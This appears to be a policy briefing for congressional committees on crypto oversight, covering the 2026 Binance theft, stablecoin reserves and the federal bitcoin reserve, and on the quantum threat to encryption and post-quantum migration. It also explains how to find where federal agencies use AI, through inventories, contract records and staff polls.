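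MiCA has weaknesses too. It doesn't cover services that nobody controls, and Europeans can still use an unlicensed foreign exchange if they approach it themselves. It also requires stablecoin issuers to keep at least 30% of their reserves in bank deposits, which they could lose if the bank fails. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC fell below 90 cents after its issuer, Circle, disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves was at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed.

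### What a committee can measure

The easiest figure to find is total market value, which was $2.13 trillion in late November, according to CoinLab's *DOJ files to forfeit over $1.1B in USDC from Binance hack* (2026). It is calculated by multiplying the price of each coin by the number of coins, so it includes coins whose owners have lost the passwords and assumes a price that would collapse if many holders sold at once. To judge how far a crash might spread, a committee would learn more by asking who has borrowed against coins and who lent the money. In late November, for example, World Liberty sold about $20 million of ether at a loss to support a loan backed by its own token.

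Stablecoin reserves matter more to ordinary holders. Anyone can count the tokens on a blockchain, but the reserves behind them are in bank accounts and government bonds that the public can't inspect. In 2021 the CFTC fined Tether $41 million after finding that it had held enough dollars to back its tokens on only 27.6% of days in a 26-month period from 2016 to 2018. The GENIUS Act's monthly reports should make reserves much easier to check, but a committee will still need to know whether the accountants looked at one day's balances or the whole month's.

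Thefts are also fairly easy to count, because stolen coins leave a trail, but a single theft can make up much of the total. The exchange Bybit lost $1.4 billion in February 2025, about 40% of the total stolen that year, according to Fortune (2025). The analysis firm Chainalysis puts losses to suspected North Korean hackers at more than $13 billion since 2021, and nearly half of that came from a single exchange in October 2026. Yearly totals are therefore a poor measure of whether exchanges in general have become safer. So is the average loss per attack, which Chainalysis says rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026.

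The number of enforcement cases depends partly on the regulator's policy. The SEC brought 46 crypto cases in 2023 and 33 in 2024, according to the consultancy Cornerstone Research. Fewer cases may mean fewer offences or a change in what the regulator chooses to prosecute. In 2025, under new leadership, the SEC dropped its case against Binance, the world's largest exchange. A committee should therefore ask how many cases were opened, how many were closed without a penalty, and why those were closed.

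A committee cannot tell from published figures who owns the coins or what an exchange owes. Some exchanges publish a "proof of reserves", which shows that they control certain coins but not whether they borrowed them or how much they owe others.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance in under four hours, the largest crypto theft on record. The public ledger provided good evidence. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Elliptic traced the coins through about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions, and that the thieves moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds. The Secret Service said it had worked with companies to freeze a significant portion of the coins within minutes. Two days after the theft the FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor.

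The trail did not show who had the money. A researcher told Greig that this group quickly passes stolen coins to Chinese money launderers, so people tracking the coins may no longer be watching North Korea. The ledger alone cannot confirm North Korea's role either, and Trump publicly doubted it on the day of the FBI's statement, according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026). Three weeks later, the Justice Department repeated the accusation in *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

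By then the government had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, about 46% of the total, and was asking a court for $1.1 billion of that. The claim covers USDC, which Circle can freeze because it issues the tokens. Nobody can freeze bitcoin that way. Elliptic estimated that about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft, according to Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in Binance hack*. This may overlap with the $2.9 billion, so members cannot add the two figures to work out how much has got away. Binance received the first money in early December, $27.8 million or less than 0.5% of the total, according to Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*.

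Members also had to rely on Binance for information about its finances. The company said it would replace every stolen coin and had covered about 95% of the value within three days, but IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) notes that it had not published a full breakdown of where the money came from. Binance first blamed an engineer's compromised laptop and then found "additional points of breach". Blockchain records would not have shown these weaknesses, which existed before the theft.

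The Block's *President Trump says they're looking into Binance hack as calls grow* (2026) reports an immediate argument in Washington over whether the Clarity Act would have helped. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who negotiated the bill, said it would have given companies legal protection to freeze suspicious transfers as soon as the police called. Amanda Fischer, a former SEC chief of staff, replied that the bill required a court order and that companies had frozen what they could anyway. A crypto lobbyist then pointed to a section that protected voluntary freezes from lawsuits. Legal protection might have helped a little, since even a short delay matters when coins move every 25 seconds. But some platforms said they had no means of stopping a transfer, and protection from lawsuits would not have changed that.

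The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, blamed "unregulated offshore exchanges". But Binance has a main regulator, in Abu Dhabi, so it is more accurate to say that American regulators could not inspect it. The Digital Chamber, an industry group, asked Congress for a law that would put exchanges under the CFTC and separate customers' money from the company's in bankruptcy, a protection FTX's customers had needed four years earlier.

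The theft also revived questions about the government's treatment of Binance. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty in 2023 to failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering, and Trump later pardoned him. In *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Responds to $6.3 Billion Binance Hack* (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026), Waters said that the pardon and the dropped SEC case had followed a payment of over $2 billion from Zhao to World Liberty, the Trump family's company. That goes further than the known facts. In the deal that became public in 2025, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund bought a stake in Binance with $2 billion of World Liberty's stablecoin. The arrangement benefited World Liberty and deserves investigation, but witnesses will find it easy to avoid the question if a committee starts from the wrong account of who paid whom.

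### The government's own coins

The United States is one of the largest known holders of bitcoin, mostly because its agencies seize coins from criminals. David Sacks, then the White House's crypto adviser, said in March 2025 that the government had sold about 195,000 seized bitcoin over a decade for $366 million. At late November's price, those coins would be worth about $12 billion.

That month Trump ordered a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve, made up mainly of seized coins that the government would not sell, and a separate stockpile of other cryptocurrencies. Agencies had 30 days to tell the Treasury what they held. Sacks put the total at about 200,000 bitcoin but said that nobody had ever done a complete audit. In 2022 the Justice Department's inspector general had already found that the Marshals Service, which stores and sells seized property, was tracking some cryptocurrency on spreadsheets.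 In July 2025 the service told a journalist that it held about 29,000 bitcoin. Other agencies hold coins too, so this figure did not prove, as some readers thought, that the government had secretly sold the rest.

Twenty months after the order, agencies were rechecking their records and officials had not decided whether to publish the totals, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Develops Bitcoin (BTC) Custody System as Agencies Recheck Holdings* (2026). The best public count comes from Arkham, a private firm. In November it linked 306,795 bitcoin, worth more than $18.7 billion, to the government, according to UA.News' *US House committee advances 20-year bitcoin reserve bill* (2026). Arkham has to infer which wallets belong to the government, and its total may include coins that a court could still award to someone else. In October 2025, for example, prosecutors asked a court for about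 127,000 bitcoin linked to an alleged fraud network in Cambodia.

The Treasury and Commerce departments have also disagreed over who should run the reserve, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump's strategic Bitcoin reserve stalls in agency turf war* (July 2026). The investigation found doubts about whether the Treasury could legally hold the coins. The order had given the Treasury 60 days to settle the legal questions.

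A bill before the House, H.R. 8957, would write the Strategic Bitcoin Reserve into law, forbid sales for at least 20 years and require agencies to report their holdings. The Financial Services Committee approved it by 28 votes to 21, with every Democrat opposed, and it has little chance of passing before January, according to The Block's *House Committee advances Strategic Bitcoin Reserve bill with narrow path to passage* (2026). Agencies could report their holdings without the ban on sales, so a committee could put the reporting requirement in a separate bill. Members who oppose the reserve would have as much reason to support that bill as those who favor it. Secrecy is a weak objection to reporting, because an agency can prove that it controls a wallet without moving the coins or revealing the key.

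### Campaign money and members' own coins

Crypto campaign groups spent $170 million on the 2026 elections, up from roughly $130 million in 2024, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* (2026). The largest, Fairshake, gets most of its money from the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The groups spent more than $60 million opposing Sherrod Brown, an industry critic and former chair of the Senate Banking Committee, in one Ohio race. Fairshake committed $30 million of that in September, shortly after the Clarity Act failed. Brown had lost his seat in 2024 to a Republican whom Fairshake backed, but he won in 2026.

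The industry's spending does not always decide the race, but it may still affect members who watched and do not want $60 million spent against them. That effect is hard to measure because members who keep quiet about an exchange leave no record of why. A committee chair could at least publish, with each crypto bill, what the industry's groups spent for or against the committee's members.

Members of Congress can also own the assets they regulate. They have to disclose purchases of more than $1,000 within 45 days, but only have to give the value as a broad range. In 2021 Lummis disclosed, a few days late, that she had bought between $50,001 and $100,000 of bitcoin. Pat Toomey, then the Banking Committee's senior Republican, reported between $1,001 and $15,000 in each of two crypto funds. Since 2022, executive branch officials who own any amount of a cryptocurrency have had to stay out of decisions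 that could directly affect its value, but the rule doesn't cover members of Congress or the president.

The president's interest is much larger, but estimates of it vary widely. Democrats estimate that the family's crypto wealth is up to $11.6 billion and that sales brought in $800 million in the first half of 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *US Senate Banking Committee advances Clarity Act in 15-9 vote*. The higher figure presumably values tokens at market prices, which the family could not get if it sold them all. In May 2026 the Senate Banking Committee voted 13 to 11 against an amendment from Senator Chris Van Hollen to bar senior officials from crypto business. Patrick Witt, a White House adviser, said any rule should apply equally "from the president to the newest intern".

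Defenders of members' holdings reply that people who use a technology understand it better, which is partly true. Someone who has sent a coin to the wrong address and found that nobody can reverse the transfer will ask better questions about consumer protection than someone who has only read a briefing. But a member can learn this with $20 of bitcoin as well as with $100,000, and the smaller holding gives the member almost no stake in the price.

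## Tracking quantum computing

A large enough quantum computer could break both the cryptography that protects bitcoin wallets and the encryption that protects government email. Nobody has built one, and experts' estimates of when someone will range from 2029 to the 2040s. Lawmakers have to act years before anyone can tell them when such a machine will arrive, because a government needs about ten years to replace its encryption, and spies can copy encrypted files today and read them once it exists.

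A remedy already exists for the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption. In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published the first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that experts believe neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve quickly.

### What the machine would break

In public-key encryption, anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. In RSA, a widely used version, the public key contains a number made by multiplying two primes, and whoever finds the primes can work out the private key. That number has up to 617 digits in RSA-2048. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could find the primes in far fewer steps. In *Quantum Computing*, testimony to a House subcommittee, the GAO's Cruz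 Cain (2025) said that an ordinary computer would need billions of years to break current public-key methods, but a powerful enough quantum computer might need only hours or days.

A spy who records an encrypted message now can keep it for decades and decrypt it if a powerful enough quantum computer is built. Switching to better encryption protects later messages but not that one, because the recording still uses the old encryption. Public-key cryptography is also used for digital signatures, so the same computer could forge a signed email from the head of a department. Forgery can't begin until the computer exists, which gives agencies a little longer to replace signatures. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (June 2026) therefore gives agencies until the end of 2030 to protect the exchange of secret keys on their most important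 systems, and until the end of 2031 for signatures.

### How the estimates fell

Qubits make mistakes easily, so designers combine many physical qubits, the actual hardware, into one reliable logical qubit. An attack on RSA needs one thousand to a few thousand logical qubits, which in most designs means hundreds of thousands or millions of physical ones, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). Headlines often give a number of qubits without specifying whether they are physical or logical.

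In 2010, the estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was about a billion physical qubits, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). Gidney and Ekerå lowered it to 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019). Gidney, a Google researcher, then lowered it to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025). Two designs from 2026 require even fewer qubits. One is in *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), and the other is by the company Alice & Bob, whose design Ivezic examines in *Alice & Bob* (2026).

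| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | What the design assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | One error per thousand operations, and links only between neighbouring qubits |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Similar hardware, with no defective qubits |
| Pinnacle, February 2026 | About 100,000 | Nearly a month | Links from each qubit to ten others, which is harder than anything yet demonstrated |
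| Alice & Bob, October 2026 | 22,593 | Just over three days | "Cat" qubits, which block one common type of error but so far exist only on small chips |

All of these savings are theoretical and come from better methods. Gidney's 2025 design needs about 1,400 logical qubits instead of 6,200, but it takes longer to run. The smallest design won't necessarily be the first one built. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) looks at the cryptography that bitcoin uses and concludes that a simple machine with half a million qubits is probably easier to build than a complicated one with fewer than 100,000. The atomic-processor paper also settles on about half a million, partly because the most compact error-correction schemes would slow the machine down. *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that Gidney's figure doesn't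 account for the faulty qubits on real chips.

Existing machines are much smaller. According to Mitchell's *New quantum study raises concerns for online banking security*, physicists at Caltech held more than 6,100 atoms in place as qubits in 2025 but had not yet linked them together to calculate. That count can't be compared directly with the 22,593 in the Alice & Bob design, which uses a different kind of qubit.

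### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca gave the usual way of deciding when to start. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until a code-breaking machine exists. If

*x* + *y* > *z*,

an adversary will be able to read some of the data while it still matters. The difference, *x* + *y* − *z*, is how many years that exposure lasts.

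The secrecy periods in the table below are illustrative. The replacement times are four years for priority systems and nine for the rest, counted from now to the federal deadlines of 2030 and 2035. The first of the three arrival dates is 2029, because Google warned in March 2026 that the machine could come that soon, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol and US Spending Watchdog Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats*. The other two are the ends of the 10-to-20-year range that the GAO takes from some experts.

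| Data | *x* | *y* | Machine in 3 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic figures before release | 0 | 4 | Exposed for 1 year | Safe | Safe |
| Tax return | 10 | 4 | Exposed for 11 years | Exposed for 4 years | Safe |
| Medical record | 50 | 9 | Exposed for 56 years | Exposed for 49 years | Exposed for 39 years |

Waiting for a firm date is a mistake, as the tax return shows. If a quantum computer that can break the encryption is ten years away and the return must stay secret for ten years, the agency must finish replacing the encryption today. For the medical record, *x* is larger than *z* in every column, so an adversary who has already copied the file will be able to read it whatever the agency does. Faster replacement would protect only the records the agency has yet to send.

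The inequality treats *z* as known when it isn't, and it can't show whether anyone has copied the data. But a committee doesn't have to settle *z*. It should ask agencies for *x* and *y*, which they can find out for their own systems.

Federal agencies used to give priority to data that would still be sensitive in 2035. Guidance from the White House budget director, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), changed the year to 2030, which brings in more systems.

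### Two laws and two sets of committees

Congress has used separate laws to fund quantum computing as a science and to address it as a security problem. The National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 set up a coordinated research programme and required a national strategy. Parts of the act lapsed in September 2023. A House renewal bill won unanimous approval in committee that year and then stalled, and a 2024 Senate bill never left committee, according to FedScoop's *Quantum initiative reauthorization gets reboot in Senate*. The current Senate bill, from January 2026, would run for five years, provide $85 million a year for NIST, and require agencies to set measures of progress and report on them to Congress. The Senate committee approved it in April, as Nextgov's *Senate committee approves quantum reauthorization bill with 7 amendments* (2026) reports, and the House Science Committee sent its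 own version to the full House by voice vote. In late September a White House official hoped a renewal would reach the president, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Draft New Quantum Sensing, Networking Plans*. Any version that has not passed by 3 January will have to be reintroduced.

The executive branch acted without waiting for Congress. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give nine companies about $2 billion, roughly ten times the government's annual spending on quantum computing, and to take a minority stake in each (The Vanguard USA, *Commerce Finalizes $100M CHIPS Award to Atom Computing*, 2026). One of the June executive orders launched a project to build a quantum computer at an Energy Department site (Defense One, 2026). GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), published in March, found that the national strategy has no performance measures for quantum computing,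 so Congress can't easily tell whether the spending is effective.

The Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act of December 2022 required the White House budget office to tell agencies how to prepare for quantum computers that could break their encryption, and to send Congress a strategy and a cost estimate. Agencies list the vulnerable systems. Unlike their annual lists of AI uses, these lists are not public, because they would show attackers where to look.

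The law gave the budget office one year after NIST's standards to tell agencies to plan their migration away from the old encryption. The guidance came in June 2026, about ten months late. The law requires progress reports to Congress only until August 2029, five years after the standards and more than a year before the first big migration deadline. Congress could extend the requirement with one sentence in a defence bill.

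The act's reports go to the Senate Homeland Security and House Oversight committees, but the research bills go through Senate Commerce and House Science. As a result, most of the members who hear about new machines don't hear how slowly agencies are replacing encryption. An annual joint hearing would give the same members both the estimates of *z* and the agencies' figures for *y*.

### What it will cost and how far it has got

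The White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024), which the 2022 law required, estimated that moving priority federal systems would cost $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. Cruz Cain told members that the report described this as a rough figure with a high level of uncertainty. Much of the money would go toward replacing old computer systems that can't run the new encryption. The administration has since brought the main deadlines forward to 2030 and 2031. If the whole sum still had to be spent, it would come to about $1.4 billion a year from 2027. The executive order takes effect only as far as Congress provides the money.

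The GAO's best evidence on progress is in another report called *Quantum Computing* (2026), published in October. It checked whether 24 large agencies had listed their vulnerable systems, worked out the funding they needed and tested the new encryption. None had done all three.

- One agency had a complete inventory, 22 had partial ones and one had none, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*.
- Eighteen lacked expertise in cryptography and had no plan to get it.
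- Twenty-one had estimated their costs but admitted that the figures were not fully accurate. Three had no estimate.
- No agency had tested post-quantum encryption on its own systems.

Size explains some of this. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* reports that one department told the auditors its unclassified systems support more than four million devices. The GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies, twelve of which agreed. But the audit ended in September 2025, and preparing a public version took another year. The findings therefore predate the June order, and some agencies may have improved since.

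Newer evidence goes to the executive branch, so Congress has to ask for it. Each agency's migration plan was due at the White House on 22 October 2026, and the National Security Agency's first report on secret systems is due to the president by 19 December. A committee could request the plans and the report, along with a list of the agencies that missed the October deadline.

The GAO's older complaint was that nobody was in charge of the effort. *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024) recommended that the National Cyber Director, a White House official, lead it, and the GAO still lists that recommendation as open. The June order partly addresses it by making the director and the budget office joint leaders. The GAO also found that the strategy documents never fully defined a code-breaking quantum computer, for example as one that can break a given key within a week. The Pinnacle design would fail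 a one-week test, but it could still be useful to a spy willing to wait a month to break one very valuable key.

### Checking company announcements

Quantum companies announce a new record every few months, and the Commerce Department has some reason to welcome good news because it holds a minority stake. Staff without a physics degree can still ask a few useful questions.

Staff should first ask whether anyone has built the machine. An estimate such as Alice & Bob's describes a machine that someone might build, and a headline saying that it "could crack" encryption in three days may not make this clear. If a company has built something, staff should ask how many logical qubits it has and how many operations they can perform before an error spoils the result. In November 2025, for example, Quantinuum announced that it had made 48 logical qubits from 98 physical ones. Gidney's attack needs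 1,400 logical qubits and about 6.5 billion operations of the most demanding kind. He allows several hundred physical qubits for each logical one to keep errors rare enough, and Quantinuum's two for each would fall far short of that.

Comparing a quantum computer with an ordinary one is also a good check, because some quantum records involve tasks with no practical use, or tasks that a better program on an ordinary machine later matched. Independent tests help most. The Energy Department has named eight scientific problems for judging the first machines that can correct their own errors, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme that checks companies' plans to build a useful machine by 2033. A committee could ask both agencies for a yearly list of which companies passed, failed or withdrew.

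The size of the largest number that a quantum computer has factored is a poor warning sign. Past demonstrations used tiny numbers such as 15 and 21, often with shortcuts that relied on knowing the answer. The record could stay tiny for years and then rise quickly once engineers solve error correction, the main obstacle.

### The case that the threat is overstated

Sceptics can cite the GAO's October report, which rated the probability of a code-breaking machine within ten years as low, according to The National's *US failure to prepare for rise of quantum computers could be 'catastrophic'* (2026). The companies that warn about quantum attacks often sell protection against them. The estimated number of qubits needed to break encryption has fallen from a billion to 22,593, but this reduction is theoretical and has not led to any real key being broken.

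The practical objection is stronger. A machine that takes about three days per key could break only about 116 keys a year. Many modern connections make a fresh key for each session, so an eavesdropper who had recorded a million conversations could decrypt only a few of them. Europol, the EU's police agency, advises organisations to use such connections now and to delete sensitive data they no longer need. These steps cost little and help even if the machine is never built. But Alice & Bob's researchers also estimate that a version with 611,000 qubits would take about an hour and a quarter per key, and some older systems protect years of traffic with one key.

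Replacing encryption in a hurry has risks too. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for the new standards, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Vought's guidance lets agencies combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both, but warns that this adds complexity.

Some of the money would be well spent even if the sceptics are right. Many agencies can't say with confidence which cryptography protects their systems, according to experts in FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), and they would need to know that to repair any serious flaw. Preparing too early for a quantum computer would mean replacing some old computers sooner than necessary. That is a less serious mistake than preparing too late, because no later spending can make a copied file secret again.

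## Finding where agencies already use AI

Many federal agencies aren't sure where they use AI or which encryption protects their systems. A committee should start with the inventories of AI uses that most agencies must publish each year. These inventories leave out a great deal, partly because the rules allow omissions and partly because the officials who compile them don't always know what their colleagues have bought.

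### Why the use is hard to see

Agencies often acquire AI as part of another purchase. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, hired ID.me to check taxpayers' identities. IRS officials did not know the service used AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March audit of the agency. A contract usually specifies the result the agency wants and leaves the method to the supplier. A supplier can also use an ordinary update to add AI to a product the agency already uses.

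Committees usually follow a programme through its spending, but AI rarely has its own line in a budget. IRS officials told GAO that AI spending is hard to track because some costs, such as shared computing platforms, don't belong to any single project. The IRS estimated that the two units most involved with AI spent over $58 million on it in fiscal 2024, excluding maintenance and some staff costs.

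AI can also influence a decision without appearing in it. In most of the IRS's tools for catching tax fraud and errors, software scores the risk and an official decides whether to investigate.

For years Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, gave immigrants it was monitoring outside detention a "Hurricane Score" from one to five to estimate how likely they were to disappear. The department does not tell the person or their lawyer the result, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five findings from an analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security*, so they are unlikely to complain to legislators about it. Since April 2025 federal rules have required a way to appeal against the most consequential uses, but they dropped an earlier duty to notify people harmed by such a system, and the right to appeal is of little use to people who don't know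 about the system.

### What the inventory must list

An executive order created the AI inventories in December 2020, and Congress wrote them into law two years later. The White House budget office, OMB, sets the details each year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to list uses they were developing, testing or running, along with any they had dropped since the previous list. The list covered both AI that agencies had built and AI they had bought, and agencies were to include a use when in doubt. Each entry gives the problem the AI is meant to solve, its output, its supplier and whether personal data is involved.

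The inventory requirement has large exceptions. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems. Basic and applied research is mostly exempt, unless the agency means to use the result or the AI already influences decisions about individuals. Agencies can also withhold entries from the public on the same grounds that let them refuse a freedom-of-information request, but not to avoid embarrassment. According to a report described in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*, more than 60 Homeland Security uses appear only on an internal list.

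Agencies report twenty common uses, such as writing first drafts, generating computer code and sorting email, in bulk and with little detail. For each use, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) gives a yes or no, the product's name and a range for the number of users, such as 1 to 100. The bulk list may still cover most of the AI that officials use in a working day. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

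The biggest gap in the inventory is the Pentagon, which OMB's guidance exempts. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform where its staff can use commercial chatbots. The number of its personnel using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 that month to 1.5 million, or about 43% of the workforce, by June 2026, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). The guidance still requires the Pentagon to publish a summary whenever it waives a required safeguard for an AI system, so committee members can at least ask for those summaries.

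Congress will also have to renew the inventory requirement, which runs for only five years from early 2023, according to the text in the U.S. Code's *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*. Otherwise, from early 2028 the lists will depend on what the sitting president orders.

### Reading the 2025 figures

The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 56 agencies filed, but only 41 listed individual uses. The rest presumably had nothing to report beyond common office tools, as was the case at the trade commission. Published figures for the inventory's growth since 2024 range from 69% to 105%, but neither measures how much the government's use of AI has grown.

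| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the first count for 2024 | 1,757 | 3,611 | About 105% |
| With the later count for 2024 | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Later count, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Later count, without NASA or the Energy Department | About 2,036 | 2,846 | About 40% |

The two counts for 2024 differ because agencies filed late. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, a day after the deadline, and was due to be updated. The Justice Department was not among the 37, and the copy of its list on its *AI Inventory* (2025) page dates from 21 January. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives the later total as 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. Comparing the finished 2025 list with the unfinished 2024 list greatly overstates the growth.

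NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use had changed much. NASA had started listing research projects that it previously left out. The Energy Department's count also rose more than fourfold, to 340. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that officials at both agencies had earlier attributed a drop in their 2024 totals to a clarified definition of research, so some of Energy's rise may be a recovery from that drop. Without these two agencies, the total grew by about 40%. The rules also held the total down in 2025, because agencies could move common tools out of it and onto the bulk list.

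Even a perfect count of entries would be a poor measure of scale, because one entry may describe a laboratory experiment and another a system that handles millions of claims. Among entries that give a stage, nearly 60% were still in development or testing and about 9% had ended, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

The inventory is better for finding particular systems. Reporters had known for months about Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people by their faces and fingerprints, but not who supplied the technology. The inventory listed the supplier as the Japanese company NEC, as Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports. Entries can also show how much the government depends on one supplier. Anthropic's Claude appears 25 times in the 2025 inventory, which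 gave a rough idea of the work agencies faced when the administration ordered them to stop using it.

### The dispute over "principal basis"

An OMB memorandum of April 2025, recorded in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), sets extra requirements for "high-impact" uses of AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The agency must test the system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

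The 2025 inventory lists 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the memorandum, some kinds of use are presumed to be high-impact, including many in policing and most that rely on biometrics such as faces or fingerprints. Officials can decide that a particular system does not qualify, and they did so for 110 uses.

The old test, from the Biden administration, was whether the AI "controlled or significantly influenced" an outcome. It covered 16.5% of the 2024 inventory, and the new test covers 12.3% of the 2025 inventory. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years. About 85% of the uses that agencies had called risky in 2024 kept the label, but 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of those 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision.

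Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all. But her test would also cover search tools and summaries that officials consult all day, and testing those would take time that agencies could spend on a system that helps decide who goes to prison.

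Some uses are hard to classify. ICE uses ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir, to extract information from warrants and criminal records about people it may arrest. Homeland Security ruled in its AI inventory that the tool is not high-impact because it only supplies cleaned-up addresses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). But the address determines where officers go, and a wrong one could put a stranger in danger. The same inventory lists 51 active high-impact uses and 46 that the department first presumed were high-impact and then ruled were not.

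A committee can test an agency's claim that a human makes the decision by asking how often officials depart from the AI's suggestions. If they follow 995 of every 1,000, the AI is probably the basis for the decisions in practice, even if the agency reports otherwise. Officials might also agree this often because the AI is nearly always right, so the agency should have some officials decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's suggestions and compare the results.

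Labeling a use high-impact matters less if nobody enforces the safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information. In January 2026, Mobile Fortify had been in use for about eight months, but ICE had not finished assessing its effects or set up an appeal process.

Homeland Security revised its list in July, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in many of the gaps. It had also downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard information it had previously published. ICE moved a licence-plate reader from full operation back to a pilot, where the rules are looser. A translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although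 the January list had it still in development. An aide could compare two versions of the same list in an afternoon and find changes that an agency may not announce.

### Contracts, staff and vendors

The next place to look is contract records, which include systems that nobody reported as AI. Contractors built or helped build 63% of the systems whose 2025 inventory entries give a developer, and 72% of those in full operation. Many contracts are listed in the government's public spending database. Palantir had long supplied Homeland Security before it first appeared in the department's AI inventory in January 2026, so someone reading the contracts could have asked about it earlier.

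When GAO asked in May 2025, IRS procurement officials had not searched their existing contracts for AI. They warned that contracts may not use the term. An official who had tried a keyword search thought it would work. The IRS also already owned contract software with an AI search function, which was listed in its inventory. Staff who search contracts should include terms for what AI does, such as "risk score", "face matching" or "identity verification", as well as names for the technology.

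Some tools never go through a contract, so a committee has to ask the people who use them. The best evidence comes from police work, where GAO surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers in 2021 about facial recognition, software that compares a photograph of a face with a database. Fourteen used it in criminal investigations, and all fourteen used systems that belonged to others, such as state police forces or private companies. Only one of the fourteen knew which outside systems its staff were using, according to GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). Officials at one agency first told GAO that their employees used no such systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches, a GAO director said in Marketplace's *Not even the government knows the full extent* (2021).

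GAO made 26 recommendations to the other 13 agencies, asking each to track the outside facial recognition systems its staff used and then assess the risks. By March 2026, agencies had carried out 17, and GAO had closed four more that no longer applied, mostly because the agency had stopped using such systems. The Secret Service now requires officers to record each use in its case files. The FBI could not show risk assessments until June 2025, four years after the report. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives still have no tracking system because they are waiting for the Justice Department's final policy, which the department has put on hold. In a 2023 follow-up, GAO urged the department to set dates for writing a policy on civil rights and facial recognition.

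The poll worked better than the official answer because it reached the people who did the searches. A committee can ask an agency to run a similar poll on AI. The poll should preferably be anonymous, because some employees will be reluctant to admit using a product that nobody approved. Employees also may not know that a product contains AI, so the question should be specific, such as "Which software scored, matched or drafted something that you acted on last month?"

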